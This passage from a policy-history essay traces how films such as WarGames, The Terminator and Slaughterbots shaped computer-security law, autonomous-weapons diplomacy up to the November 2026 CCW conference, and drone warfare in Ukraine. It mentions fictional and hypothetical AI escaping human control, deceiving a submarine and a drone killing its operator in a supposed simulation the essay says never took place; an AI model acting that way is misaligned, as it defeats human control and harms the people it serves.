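Congress took up the film more openly. On September 26, 1983, Representative Dan Glickman of Kansas opened a House subcommittee hearing on computer security by showing about four minutes of *WarGames*. The witnesses included Neal Patrick, a seventeen-year-old member of the 414s, a group of young Milwaukee hackers named after their telephone area code. The group had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory and one at a New York cancer hospital.

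Members of Congress also used the film when working on the first federal computer crime law, passed in October 1984 as part of a large crime bill. The House Judiciary Committee called the film "a realistic representation" of a personal computer's ability to dial numbers and gain access, in a passage that the nostalgia site Throwbacks quotes. This was a fairly careful use of fiction, because the committee endorsed the film's portrayal of access by modem without mentioning its plot about a computer starting a war. The law made it a crime to break into a computer for classified information or financial records, or to interfere with government machines. Congress expanded it in 1986 into the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which is still the main American law on hacking.

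The technology lawyer Kevin Bankston, who wrote about the hearings in New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018), told MEL Magazine that no other film or text had affected American cybersecurity policy so directly. Throwbacks makes the stronger claim that Reagan led the push for the law after he learned of the problem. But members of Congress had been introducing computer crime bills since 1977, so the film at most helped an existing proposal to pass.

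### The directive and the National Security Agency

The White House's signed *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984) attributes the threat to foreign nations, which already exploited electronic systems "extensively", and to terrorists and criminals, who could learn to do so. It does not mention teenagers or accidental war. Reagan set up a steering group of cabinet members and a lower committee of officials headed by the holder of Latham's post. He made the director of the NSA the "National Manager" for the security of these systems, with authority to examine government computers for weaknesses, approve all security standards and review departments' security budgets every year.

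These powers extended beyond military secrets to "sensitive, but unclassified" information whose loss could harm national security. Civilian departments held a great deal of information that could fall into that category. The NSA was a secretive military agency whose job was to spy on foreigners, and it was not allowed to spy on Americans. Civil libertarians objected to giving it a say over the computers of agencies that dealt with ordinary citizens. They also feared that officials would use the new category to withhold information that had never been secret.

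Under the directive, companies were to be "encouraged, advised, and, where appropriate, assisted", and the NSA needed a department head's approval to examine that department's facilities. This is less authority than Kaplan describes when he writes that the directive put the NSA in charge of securing every computer in the United States, including private ones. Officials had narrowed the policy before Reagan signed it. An undated later draft of the *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* aimed to protect "the Nation's" systems, which the final version changed to "the government's".

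Despite alarm in Washington, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, called the directive a positive step in its June 1985 testimony, *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985). Events in 1986 strengthened the critics' case. Military and intelligence officials visited Mead Data Central, the company behind the Lexis and Nexis databases, to discuss limiting foreigners' access to information that was already public. In October, John Poindexter, Reagan's national security adviser, issued the Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986), whose broad definition of such information included economic, agricultural and financial data. The White House withdrew the policy in March 1987 after protests from Congress, librarians and the database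 industry.

Congress then passed the Computer Security Act of 1987, which Reagan signed the following January. Glickman had introduced the bill, H.R. 145, but Kaplan gives most of the credit to Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat who did not want a presidential order to blur the line between foreign spying and domestic life. The act made the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency now called the National Institute of Standards and Technology, responsible for writing security standards for unclassified federal computers. The NSA could advise the bureau and kept its authority over classified systems. Departments had to identify their sensitive systems, write security plans and train their staff.

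In its testimony on *The Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987), the GAO noted that the directive already covered much of what the bill was meant to do. The two sides mostly agreed that government computers needed protection but disagreed about who should provide it. In securitization terms, Congress accepted the threat but rejected one of the measures that came with it. In 1990 the White House replaced NSDD-145 with a directive that covered only national security systems.

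### A cause or an opening

The film plausibly caused the policy. Ware's warning had failed to reach a president for sixteen years, but Reagan asked about the danger within days of watching the film. The 1977 directive dealt with telecommunications, while the draft of September 1983 also covered computers. Kaplan adds that after the fight with Congress, the subject disappeared from high-level politics for about a decade, until real intrusions brought it back. Experts inside the government evidently found it hard to get attention without outside help.

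The directive's content, however, came from people who had known about the weakness long before the film came out. They built on an existing policy, worked from an NSA draft and described the threat as the NSA saw it. They also had their own reason to add computers, because telephone networks and computers were merging into one system. The film probably gave these officials an opening, but the 414s were national news by September 1983 and could easily have served the same purpose. My best guess, from the dates alone, is that the film moved the policy forward by months rather than years. A memo from that summer connecting Vessey's answer to deGraffenreid's group would support a stronger claim.

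Griffin (2018) argues in *The Good Guys Win* that fiction played an essential part in Reagan's worldview and national strategy. Weinberg denies that films changed Reagan's policies on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union, and says Reagan watched them for entertainment. Even if Griffin is right, that would not show that *WarGames* led to the 1984 directive.

Reynolds (2023), in *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*, worries that talk of science fiction draws officials' attention away from practical and even dull uses of technology. In this case, officials worked on a dull part of the story, an unguarded telephone line, rather than the spectacular part. They did not address the film's warning about automation, which also had a basis in fact. In November 1979, a training exercise loaded into a NORAD computer had appeared on warning screens as a Soviet attack, and in June 1980 a faulty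 chip caused further false alarms. Lasker recalls in MEL Magazine that the general in charge of NORAD liked the script because the Pentagon kept pressing him to take people out of the launch decision and speed it up. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who advised the writers, believes that both superpowers put more people back into the decision after the film. NSDD-145 provides no evidence for this because it does not cover launch decisions.

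### Biden and Mission: Impossible

Forty years later, journalists told a similar story about President Joe Biden. On October 30, 2023, he signed an executive order on AI that, among many other things, required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. The Associated Press reported that at Camp David he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which an AI called the Entity escapes human control and tricks a Russian submarine into sinking itself. Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, who watched it with him, said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

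Reed was an eyewitness and spoke within months, so his account of Camp David is better evidence than anyone's memory of Vessey's answer. But he had also led work on the order and was promoting it when he told the story. His remark concerns Biden's worries and does not connect the film to any provision. The White House had announced on July 21, nine days after the film opened in the United States, that it was preparing an order, and aides had separately shown Biden faked images of himself and demonstrations of voice cloning. Reed's account is evidence that the film added to a concern Biden already had, but not that he would otherwise have signed a different order, or none. Much of the text dealt with fraud, discrimination, privacy and jobs, which have little to do with the Entity. Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term.

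## The Terminator and the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Scholars know more about how *The Terminator* figures in the UN talks on autonomous weapons than about the weekend Reagan watched *WarGames*. They have interviewed campaigners, run a survey experiment and read eight years of American diplomatic papers. The talks began in 2014, and in November 2026 another conference ended without a decision to negotiate a treaty. Opponents of a treaty have complained from the start that the name "killer robots" persuades people by frightening them.

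### A report and a name

On November 19, 2012, the advocacy group Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots*. Despite the subtitle, the text mostly used the drier term "fully autonomous weapons". *Losing Humanity* said that no army had such weapons yet, cited experts who expected them within twenty to thirty years, and asked governments to ban them in advance.

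The researchers' reasons had little to do with Skynet, which is dangerous because it stops obeying. In one example, a mother runs after her two children and shouts at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier would probably understand, but a machine might register one person running towards it and two people with weapons. The researchers also doubted that a court could hold anyone responsible if people were killed. And they worried about dictators, because soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, while a robot would always obey the order.

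Two days later the Pentagon issued a directive on autonomy in weapons. Officials had been drafting it for some time, so it can't have been a reply. It requires designs to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define what is appropriate.

A coalition of nongovernmental organizations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London in April 2013 and posed for photographers with a mock robot. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch coordinated the campaign. Its best-known member was Jody Williams, who had shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize for campaigning against landmines.

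The name "killer robots" had a practical purpose. Diplomats call the subject "lethal autonomous weapons systems", a term that means nothing to most newspaper readers and whose acronym, LAWS, is confusing in a discussion of law. "Killer robots" makes clear what the weapons do and encourages disapproval. Several of the campaign's founders had worked against landmines and cluster bombs, and had seen those weapons' bad reputation restrain even some governments that never signed the treaties banning them.

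Critics called this scaremongering. The law professor Gregory McNeal had complained about it in *Forbes* two months before the launch, in "Fear and the Killer Robot Meme". The name "killer robot" suggests a humanoid with murderous intentions, which nobody was building, and makes people afraid before lawyers have worked out whether the weapons would break any rule. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, specialists in military law, argued in the same year that autonomous weapons were not unlawful in themselves and that a ban would be premature. If they were right that such weapons might one day spare civilians, a ban supported out of fear could lead to more civilian deaths.

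The term "killer robot" is a more accurate description than its critics allowed, since a machine that circles until it finds a tank and then dives on it is a robot that kills. The problem is that the term also brings the Terminator to mind. Sharkey often had to explain to interviewers that he did not mean the Terminator, so presumably many of them thought he did.

### Who used science fiction, and for what

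Carpenter (2016), in *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus*, studied how campaigners used such stories. Scholars of international relations had already written much about *Battlestar Galactica*, Harry Potter and zombies, but they had rarely checked whether these stories affected policy. Carpenter, a political scientist who had studied why campaigners take up some causes and neglect others, interviewed leading members of the campaign at length and took part in its main events as an observer.

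Campaigners used science fiction selectively to get attention. In February 2014, when a remake of *RoboCop* reached cinemas, Wareham wrote a piece for the campaign's website titled "Robocop Hits the Right Messages". In the remake, American law forbids armed robots on American streets because a machine feels nothing when it kills, and the manufacturer gets around the law by putting a badly injured policeman inside one. That plot is much closer to the campaign's argument about responsibility than a machine uprising would be. On May 7, six days before the first expert meeting in Geneva, Wareham published another piece, "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots".

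Journalists used the films for headlines. *The Economist* asked "Terminator or Robocop?" in 2013, and a *Wall Street Journal* blog announced "Judgment Day" for killer robots on the day the Geneva meeting opened. Opponents used the same films to make the campaign look unserious. Campaigners had no control over which film a picture editor put next to their names, whichever one they chose to mention themselves.

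Carpenter discusses the influence of science fiction as "constitutive", by which scholars mean that stories help determine what people can imagine and talk about, without necessarily pushing them towards a particular decision. This is plausible, since a diplomat who hears the words "autonomous weapon" for the first time probably already has a picture of one. But it is hard to test, because almost everyone in the debate grew up with that picture and researchers have no comparison group. Interviews are of limited help, since campaigners who want governments to take them seriously have a reason to play down the films' influence.

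### Does the label frighten people?

Kevin Young and Carpenter tested a narrower claim in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018). They surveyed 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons and varied the wording and order of the questions. Some people read the phrase "killer robots" and others a neutral description. Some answered questions about science fiction films first, to bring the films to mind, and others answered them afterwards. Neither the label nor the reminder of the films had a general effect on opposition to the weapons, though both should have raised it if the critics were right.

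People who had watched many films about armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons than other people were. Among those who had watched the most, being reminded of the films seems to have increased opposition further.

The survey found no effect from the label, which counts against the charge of scaremongering, but it could have missed a small one. A comparison between two groups of 500, for example, has a margin of error of about six percentage points. Some people who read the neutral description may also have known the phrase from the news. The films may have made heavy viewers wary of armed machines, or people who were already wary may enjoy such films. The survey also polled the American public, not the diplomats who had to agree on a treaty under instructions from their governments.

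Other information had a larger effect on public opinion. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked on the Pentagon's autonomy policy, ran two survey experiments for *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016). Americans were much more willing to use autonomous weapons if this would protect American troops, and more willing to develop them if other countries or armed groups were doing so.

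This matters legally as well as politically. Human Rights Watch had relied partly on the Martens Clause, an 1899 provision under which "the dictates of public conscience" give people some protection where no treaty does. If much of the opposition disappears when the machine protects one's own side, public conscience is a weak basis for a ban.

### The good Terminator

The *Terminator* films also feature a machine that guards the human side. In the 1991 sequel, the resistance reprogrammes a Terminator and sends it back in time to protect the young John Connor, who orders it not to kill anyone. When it later uses a machine gun to drive off a crowd of police officers, its display shows zero human casualties.

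Most commentary on the CCW talks had treated the films as a source of fear. In a 2023 article in *Cooperation and Conflict*, the international relations scholars Tom Watts and Ingvild Bode distinguished the stories about intelligent machines in the first two films, both hopeful and hostile. They then read the written contributions that the United States made to the talks from 2014 to 2022 to see which of these stories appeared there.

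Watts and Bode found a hopeful story in American officials' statements, and call it the "machine guardian". In this story, machines protect people from physical harm, carry out the commands of human decision-makers and use force with superhuman accuracy. In a 2018 working paper, for instance, the American delegation listed ways autonomy could reduce harm to civilians, such as munitions that disable themselves and better identification of targets.

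The American papers tell a hopeful story that resembles the second film in theme. This does not show that the film influenced the officials, because the same ideas were available elsewhere. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, from 1942, already required robots to protect people and obey orders. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in 2010 that unmanned systems might behave more ethically than soldiers. Any delegation that wants to keep a weapon also has a motive to call it accurate, regardless of which films its members have seen.

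Watts and Bode interpret the submissions without trying to trace them back to the film. Their main conclusion is that people can use the stories in the *Terminator* films to oppose regulation as well as support it, and that conclusion does not depend on tracing the submissions to the film.

American commanders have also invoked the hostile Terminator. In 2016 General Paul Selva, vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, used the phrase "Terminator conundrum" for the question of what happens when AI directs a machine that can kill. In 2017 he told a Senate committee that it would not be reasonable to put robots in charge of taking human lives. He warned against unleashing "a set of robots that we don't know how to control".

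That warning combines autonomous weapons with loss of control, much as the films do. A campaigner could have given the same warning, but Selva wanted the Pentagon to keep its own rules on human responsibility and did not ask for a treaty. A reference to *The Terminator* alone does not show which side a speaker is on. Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defence, said in the same period that people thought of Skynet when he talked about his plans for AI, while he thought more of Iron Man, a hero in a powered suit.

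### Thirteen years of mandates

The CCW, which dates from 1980, has separate protocols restricting particular kinds of weapons, including booby traps and incendiary weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In November 2013, a year after *Losing Humanity*, they agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes the informal expert meetings that followed in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The review conference of December 2016 replaced these meetings with a formal Group of Governmental Experts, as recorded in the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016). Review conferences take place about every five years and can change a group's task.

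At the group's first session, in November 2017, campaigners showed delegates the short film *Slaughterbots*. Two years later the members of the CCW endorsed eleven guiding principles, including one that policymakers should not treat these technologies as if they were people. This is probably the closest the diplomats have come to responding to *The Terminator*, although they did not name it. Both camps could accept the principle, because opponents of a ban were tired of hearing about evil robots and campaigners wanted people to remain responsible for killings.

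The group's task slowly became more definite. In December 2021 the members asked it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In November 2023 they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding what kind of instrument it would be (United Nations, 2025). In diplomatic usage, "elements" are pieces of a text that may or may not become a treaty.

In the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, the Dutch ambassador said that the group had never had a three-year mandate before. It had to report to the review conference at the end of 2026, and the members hoped that it would finish a year early. But according to a United Nations transcript, the group adopted its final report, by consensus, on September 4, 2026.

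Meanwhile, autonomous weapons became less hypothetical. In 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that forces allied with the country's government had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, in a 2020 operation against retreating fighters. The panel described weapons that could attack without a data link to an operator. It did not say that the drone picked its own targets on that occasion or that it killed anyone, but newspapers announced the first killing by a killer robot.

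The Associated Press report *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, published by KSL in November 2026, is more careful. It reports activists' claim that armed drones that can strike independently have been used in a few conflict zones, but adds that they have not been widely used. The photograph above it shows a Ukrainian long-range drone being launched, where an editor ten years earlier might well have chosen a Terminator-style metal skeleton.

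### The Review Conference of November 2026

Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a plan for a treaty. They wanted twenty-five days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. The protocol would bind the states that ratified it. On October 23, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was about to chair the committee responsible, proposed a slower timetable, with fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026) reported both plans in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, published in a newsletter that follows the talks.

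When the conference opened in Geneva on Monday, November 16, Russia immediately objected to the agenda in a dispute over the rights of observers, as Arete News describes in *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), citing Politico and American public radio, reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that over the rest of the week Russia kept out the observers, including the European Union, and delegates continued the talks informally to get around its veto.

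The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts. Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. On the other side, Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria were among the states that softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving without any agreement.

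Negotiators announced a deal at half past four on Saturday morning, November 21. Under the deal, the expert group is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons during 2027 and 2028. States put off choosing between a binding protocol and a voluntary framework until the drafting is finished, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The final report omits the word "negotiate" because Russia refused to accept it, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

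This is some progress from the 2023 mandate, since the group now has to write an instrument and not just elements of one. It keeps the deadline from Schialer's plan but drops the commitment to a treaty. The United States did not get everything it wanted either. It had asked for five years and optional rules, but the group has two years, and whether the rules will be optional is still undecided.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but admitted that others might focus on its shortcomings. The Swiss government, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, defended it as a step forward and pointed out that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC, 2026).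 Stop Killer Robots, as the campaign now calls itself, called the outcome a "watered-down mandate". The critics' main worry seems justified, because every member will have the same veto in 2028 that Russia had in 2026.

### How many states want a treaty?

Reports on the conference give very different numbers of supporters, mostly because they count different things. The smallest, seven, is the number of states that made the formal proposal. Halfway through the week, the campaign Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the same 98 as states "supporting or open to negotiating" such an instrument, which is a looser test than the campaign's headline implies. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, gives a figure of around 100 countries, which is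 probably the campaign's figure, rounded, or a similar count.

The largest number, 163, comes from an October 29 vote on a UN resolution, which Løvold cites as evidence of broad support for international controls. All 193 UN members can vote on such a resolution, while the CCW has 128 parties. Voting for a resolution also doesn't commit a country to joining a treaty. The United States voted for the first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 while opposing binding rules in Geneva.

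The best estimate is therefore that about a hundred states want binding rules or would at least negotiate them. If all ninety-eight states the campaign counts are parties to the convention, they make up 77 per cent of its members. That would be a comfortable majority if the CCW voted, but it decides by consensus, so any one of the other thirty can still prevent a decision.

Some of those thirty may have no firm view, so there may be fewer than thirty active opponents. Reuters names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents, and diplomats who spoke to Politico add four others. Russia blocked formal negotiations throughout the week, while the others argued for weaker rules. It is unknown whether the United States would have used its own veto if Russia had given way.

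### The name or the interests of military powers

The campaigners' warnings are fairly restrained compared with apocalyptic stories. Their referent object is usually civilians. Shortly before the conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that inaction would leave civilians "dangerously exposed" to new military technology. The American story of the machine guardian is also about protecting civilians, so both sides claim to speak for the same people. The campaigners also asked for an ordinary treaty that would limit what governments may do in an emergency, which is nearly the opposite of the exceptional powers the Copenhagen School had in mind.

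Some campaigners and news reports do make larger claims. Nicole van Rooijen, the campaign's executive director, said after the conference that delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk". KSL reported that Pope Leo XIV and humanitarian groups have framed the issue as existential. It also linked the outcome to experts' warnings about AI systems escaping human control, a danger that a weapons treaty would do little to reduce. Readers new to the subject could easily conclude from that report that the Geneva delegates had failed to prevent a machine uprising.

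The opponents include several of the countries that develop, sell or expect to need such weapons, and the points above don't explain why these countries objected. Stanciuc notes that the Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command only a month earlier. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law covers the technology, and it cited one of its own earlier papers to say that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests. A duller name for the weapons probably would not have changed either government's position. A diplomat who attended told Reuters that "the military powers managed to impose many obstacles".

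The treaty's supporters answer Russia's legal argument by saying that governments wrote the laws of war for human decisions. The ICRC adds that an autonomous weapon can be unpredictable in a way that a bullet is not. A commander can't easily judge whether an attack will be lawful without knowing where and when the weapon will strike. This argument doesn't depend on films about robots, and Russia would presumably have rejected it even if no such films existed.

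An earlier success in the same forum also suggests that interests matter more. In 1995 the members of the CCW, under the same consensus rule, banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. Human Rights Watch had campaigned for that ban and later cited it as a model for autonomous weapons. Blinding lasers are horrifying, but armies could do without them and keep their other lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs. Far fewer commanders think they can do without autonomy in drones, because a drone that finds its own target can keep going when the enemy jams its radio link, as routinely happens in Ukraine.

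Persuasion can still change these interests, however, because they depend partly on what officials expect the next war to look like. The Pentagon, for example, hopes that AI will preserve its lead over its rivals. Military powers also can't prevent other states from making a treaty without them. When the CCW failed to ban landmines and cluster munitions, groups of states negotiated treaties elsewhere, in 1997 and 2008, and the United States, Russia and China stayed out. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons could do the same. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left the landmine treaty because they fear Russia, so a treaty of this kind can lose members when they feel threatened.

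The name probably did more to start the talks than to decide how they went. Within a year, campaigners got a slow UN forum to put on its agenda a weapon that they said did not yet exist, and newspapers still use their phrase. They had help from Christof Heyns, a UN human rights investigator, who called for a moratorium in the spring of 2013. Nobody can properly separate the name's influence from his, because there was no country or period in which the campaign used a different name.

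The image of a machine that acts entirely alone may have made it easier for governments to propose definitions that no existing weapon met, as Germany and China did in 2018. It also draws attention away from software such as Lavender, which suggests people in Gaza as targets but leaves the final approval to an officer, a difference that may matter little to the people on its lists.

Campaigners seem to have noticed the problem. In her statement after the conference, van Rooijen listed "AI in the targeting cycle" among the technologies already on the battlefield, and Stop Killer Robots now campaigns against "digital dehumanisation" as well as killer robots. But the instrument the expert group has to draft by 2028 is about lethal autonomous weapons, so software that only recommends targets may well fall outside it.

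## The Slaughterbots film and the rogue drone story

In November 2017 a group of AI researchers and activists released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which tiny drones massacre people, and presented it as fiction. In May 2023 an American colonel told a conference that a drone had killed its own operator in a simulation, and news sites around the world reported this as fact, though no such simulation had taken place. The film is about autonomous weapons that do exactly what their owners want, while the colonel's story is about a drone that its operator could not control.

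### A fictional product launch

*Slaughterbots* lasts just under eight minutes. The head of an invented company, StratoEnergetics, demonstrates on stage a drone that fits in his palm. It recognizes faces, dodges, and carries a small explosive charge, which it uses to blow open a mannequin's skull. Swarms of these drones later attack politicians on Capitol Hill and students around the world. The killers chose the students by what they had posted online. A newsreader tells people to avoid crowds and shutter their windows. Stuart Russell then appears as himself and calls the film "more than just speculation", in a passage quoted by the news organization WORLD.

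In an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (Crowder, 2017), Russell said that he and his colleagues had failed to explain the danger of autonomous weapons to the public, journalists, soldiers and diplomats. A very senior Pentagon official had assured him "with a straight face" that such weapons would not take over the world like Skynet, but Russell was not worried about that. He wrote a one-page outline for *Slaughterbots*, though the production company kept little of it. The Future of Life Institute paid for the film. The drones are entirely computer-generated.

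Russell argued that a remotely piloted drone needs a pilot, so the supply of pilots limits the size of an attack. Software removes that limit, much as it lets Google serve a billion customers without a billion employees. He said that somebody who wants to send a few dozen drones may as well use pilots, and that autonomy becomes necessary only at tens of thousands.

He thought for the same reason that a treaty could work even if small groups could build a few such weapons at home. Anyone can look up the recipe for a chemical weapon, but the Chemical Weapons Convention keeps large quantities off the market, partly because chemical companies have to check who is ordering them. He thought a ban on autonomous weapons within ten years was less likely than not. The expert group in Geneva now has until 2028 just to draft an instrument, so a ban almost certainly won't come within those ten years.

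### Scharre's objections and the makers' reply

The film's best-known critic was Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had led the Pentagon working group behind the 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons. By 2017 he was at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank partly funded by defence contractors. That December he published his objections in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, and CNAS reprinted the opening as *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). In that opening, he wrote that the film "works great" as propaganda but "fails miserably" as an argument for a ban.

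Scharre accepted that engineers could build the drone, but he doubted four of the film's assumptions about people and institutions, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes from his article. The film assumes that governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence exists, that governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks. He rated these assumptions from "questionable, at best" to "completely fanciful".

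Russell replied in the same magazine in January 2018, together with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. The blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (bitwrench, 2018) reproduces long extracts.

On mass production, the film's makers pointed to the Switchblade, an American anti-personnel drone with a 60-centimetre wingspan that factories were already producing in large numbers. It still needed a radio link, but the Pentagon was funding research into drones that could hunt in packs with little or no radio contact. In 2016 the US military had also released 103 small Perdix drones from three fighter jets. The drones were unarmed, but the film's makers thought it would be hard to explain flying so many in close formation just for reconnaissance.

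Scharre and the film's makers disagreed more sharply about defences. Scharre wrote that the US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam, hack or ensnare small drones, and that something as simple as chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. The makers replied that Britain had every reason to stop the German bombers during the Blitz, yet after 40,000 sorties its countermeasures were at most 1.5 per cent effective, lower than when the bombing began. A later example from the same war supports Scharre. In the summer of 1944, British gunners and fighter pilots learned within three months to bring down most of Germany's pilotless V-1 flying bombs.

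Scharre and the film's makers disagreed less about terrorist access than the headlines suggested. Scharre thought the technology for turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons was "already too ubiquitous to stop", but he doubted that terrorists would get military-grade weapons in large numbers. The makers expected commercial production to make small autonomous drones cheaper than AK-47 rifles. At that price, the Islamic State could have bought millions with its estimated 2015 budget of $2 billion, had they been on sale. The makers added that a state can attack with thousands of tanks or aircraft, while a terrorist group can reach that scale only with autonomous weapons, so an arms race would shift power towards such groups.

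But buying millions of drones is easier than using them. If one person needs five minutes to unpack, arm and check each drone, preparing a million would take about forty years of full-time work. Launchers packed at the factory would cut that time a great deal, but the group would then need a supplier on the scale of an army's.

Scharre responded again in February. In CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), he observed that both sides agreed about what was technically feasible but disagreed about how institutions would react. Rebels had just sent thirteen homemade drones against a Russian air base in Syria, and he expected more such attacks, larger and more autonomous, and eventually swarms. He did not think non-state groups would reach a scale that deserved the name "weapons of mass destruction".

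### Drones with onboard targeting in real wars

The war in Ukraine has since shown that the film's makers were right about mass production. Ukrainian workshops and factories alone made well over a million small attack drones in 2024. Schneier (2023), in *The Future of Drone Warfare*, quotes Pavlo Tsybenko, the head of a drone academy near Kyiv. His staff built drones that could carry 2.5 kilograms of explosives for up to $400 each, using parts bought on AliExpress and batteries from Tesla cars. The technology blogger dshr (2024), in *Drones*, estimated that the war had made precision strikes ten to a hundred times cheaper, but said it had not yet produced slaughterbots.

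Russell's reasoning about pilots has proved less accurate. Scharre told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that Ukraine had tens of thousands of drones at the front, that people controlled most of them remotely, and that the drones were not really cooperating with one another. Armies at war found the pilots they needed, though their drones fly over weeks and months, not in one huge wave as in Russell's scenario.

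Drones in Ukraine became more autonomous mainly because jamming led engineers to add software that takes over part of the pilot's job. In the simplest version, the pilot marks a target on the screen and the drone flies the last stretch alone. According to the Ukrainian agency UNN's *Без GPS и постоянной связи* (2026) ("Without GPS or constant contact"), AI helps drones navigate, recognize targets and correct their course under jamming. A Ukrainian soldier told Martyshchenko, in *«Знайшов – уразив»* ("Found it, hit it"), that the AI can detect a target from a kilometre away and put a square around it before the operator notices anything.

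A drone is an autonomous weapon if it attacks without an operator's approval. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and choose targets by itself. The claim comes from Russia's enemy, but such a drone would no longer be technically surprising. The only difference between an autonomous drone and one that leaves the attack to its operator may be a line of code, so an investigator would struggle to tell from the wreckage which kind it was.

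Reports from the autumn of 2026 describe a transition towards autonomous drones. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, remarks that a battlefield full of such weapons sounds like dystopian science fiction, but a race towards them implies that they do not yet dominate the front. Fuchs (2026), in *KI am Schlachtfeld*, reports that both sides use drones in large numbers and increasingly fly them with AI. According to Kakissis (2026), in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, thinks AI may be leading battlefield decisions as early as 2027.

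Scharre was almost literally right about chicken wire as a defence. Both armies hang nets over roads near the front. Tsybenko said his own drone was almost impossible to shoot down and that "only a net can help". He predicted that governments all over Europe would have to put nets above their buildings. A net over a road does little to protect people who live beside it. Jamming works until the other side installs targeting software or steers the drone through a fibre-optic cable.

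Drones can also defend against other drones. Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* (2024) describes a 2021 test in Utah of the DroneHunter, which goes after intruding drones. When Crowder suggested that swarms might fight swarms, Russell replied that defenders would need swarms in position almost everywhere. The computer security researcher Nicholas Weaver feared that slaughterbots were coming, so he wanted the American government to fund many small research projects on defences that police could use in cities, where secret military equipment would be no help.

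Terrorists have not carried out anything like the attacks in the film, so Scharre's forecast about scale has held up so far. However, the World Economic Forum (2022) cites the UN's finding that non-state groups had received the Turkish Kargu drone, which its manufacturer claimed had face recognition and an "autonomous hit" capability. The military affairs site War on the Rocks quotes Tegmark's warning of a million killer drones leaving the back of a single truck. A large truck carries about 25 tonnes, so each drone could weigh at most 25 grams, including its explosive. The closest real event came in June 2025, when Ukraine's security service hid 117 drones in trucks and flew them at Russian bombers on their airfields. This was a government attack on military targets, and each drone had a pilot.

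Small drones have hunted civilians as they do in the film, but with human pilots. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian forces had committed crimes against humanity by using drones to kill civilians in and around Kherson. The operators could see their victims on a screen. The film's makers were right that armies could use such weapons against civilians, but the ban they wanted on autonomous weapons would not have covered these killings.

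### From a colonel's talk to a headline

On May 23 and 24, 2023, the Royal Aeronautical Society, a British professional body, hosted a conference on air combat in London with nearly seventy speakers. One was Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. The society's magazine editors summarized the event in Robinson and Bridgewater (2023), *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, a long article that also covered satellites, late payments to small firms and the Swedish air force. They put Hamilton's talk under the heading "AI – is Skynet here already?"

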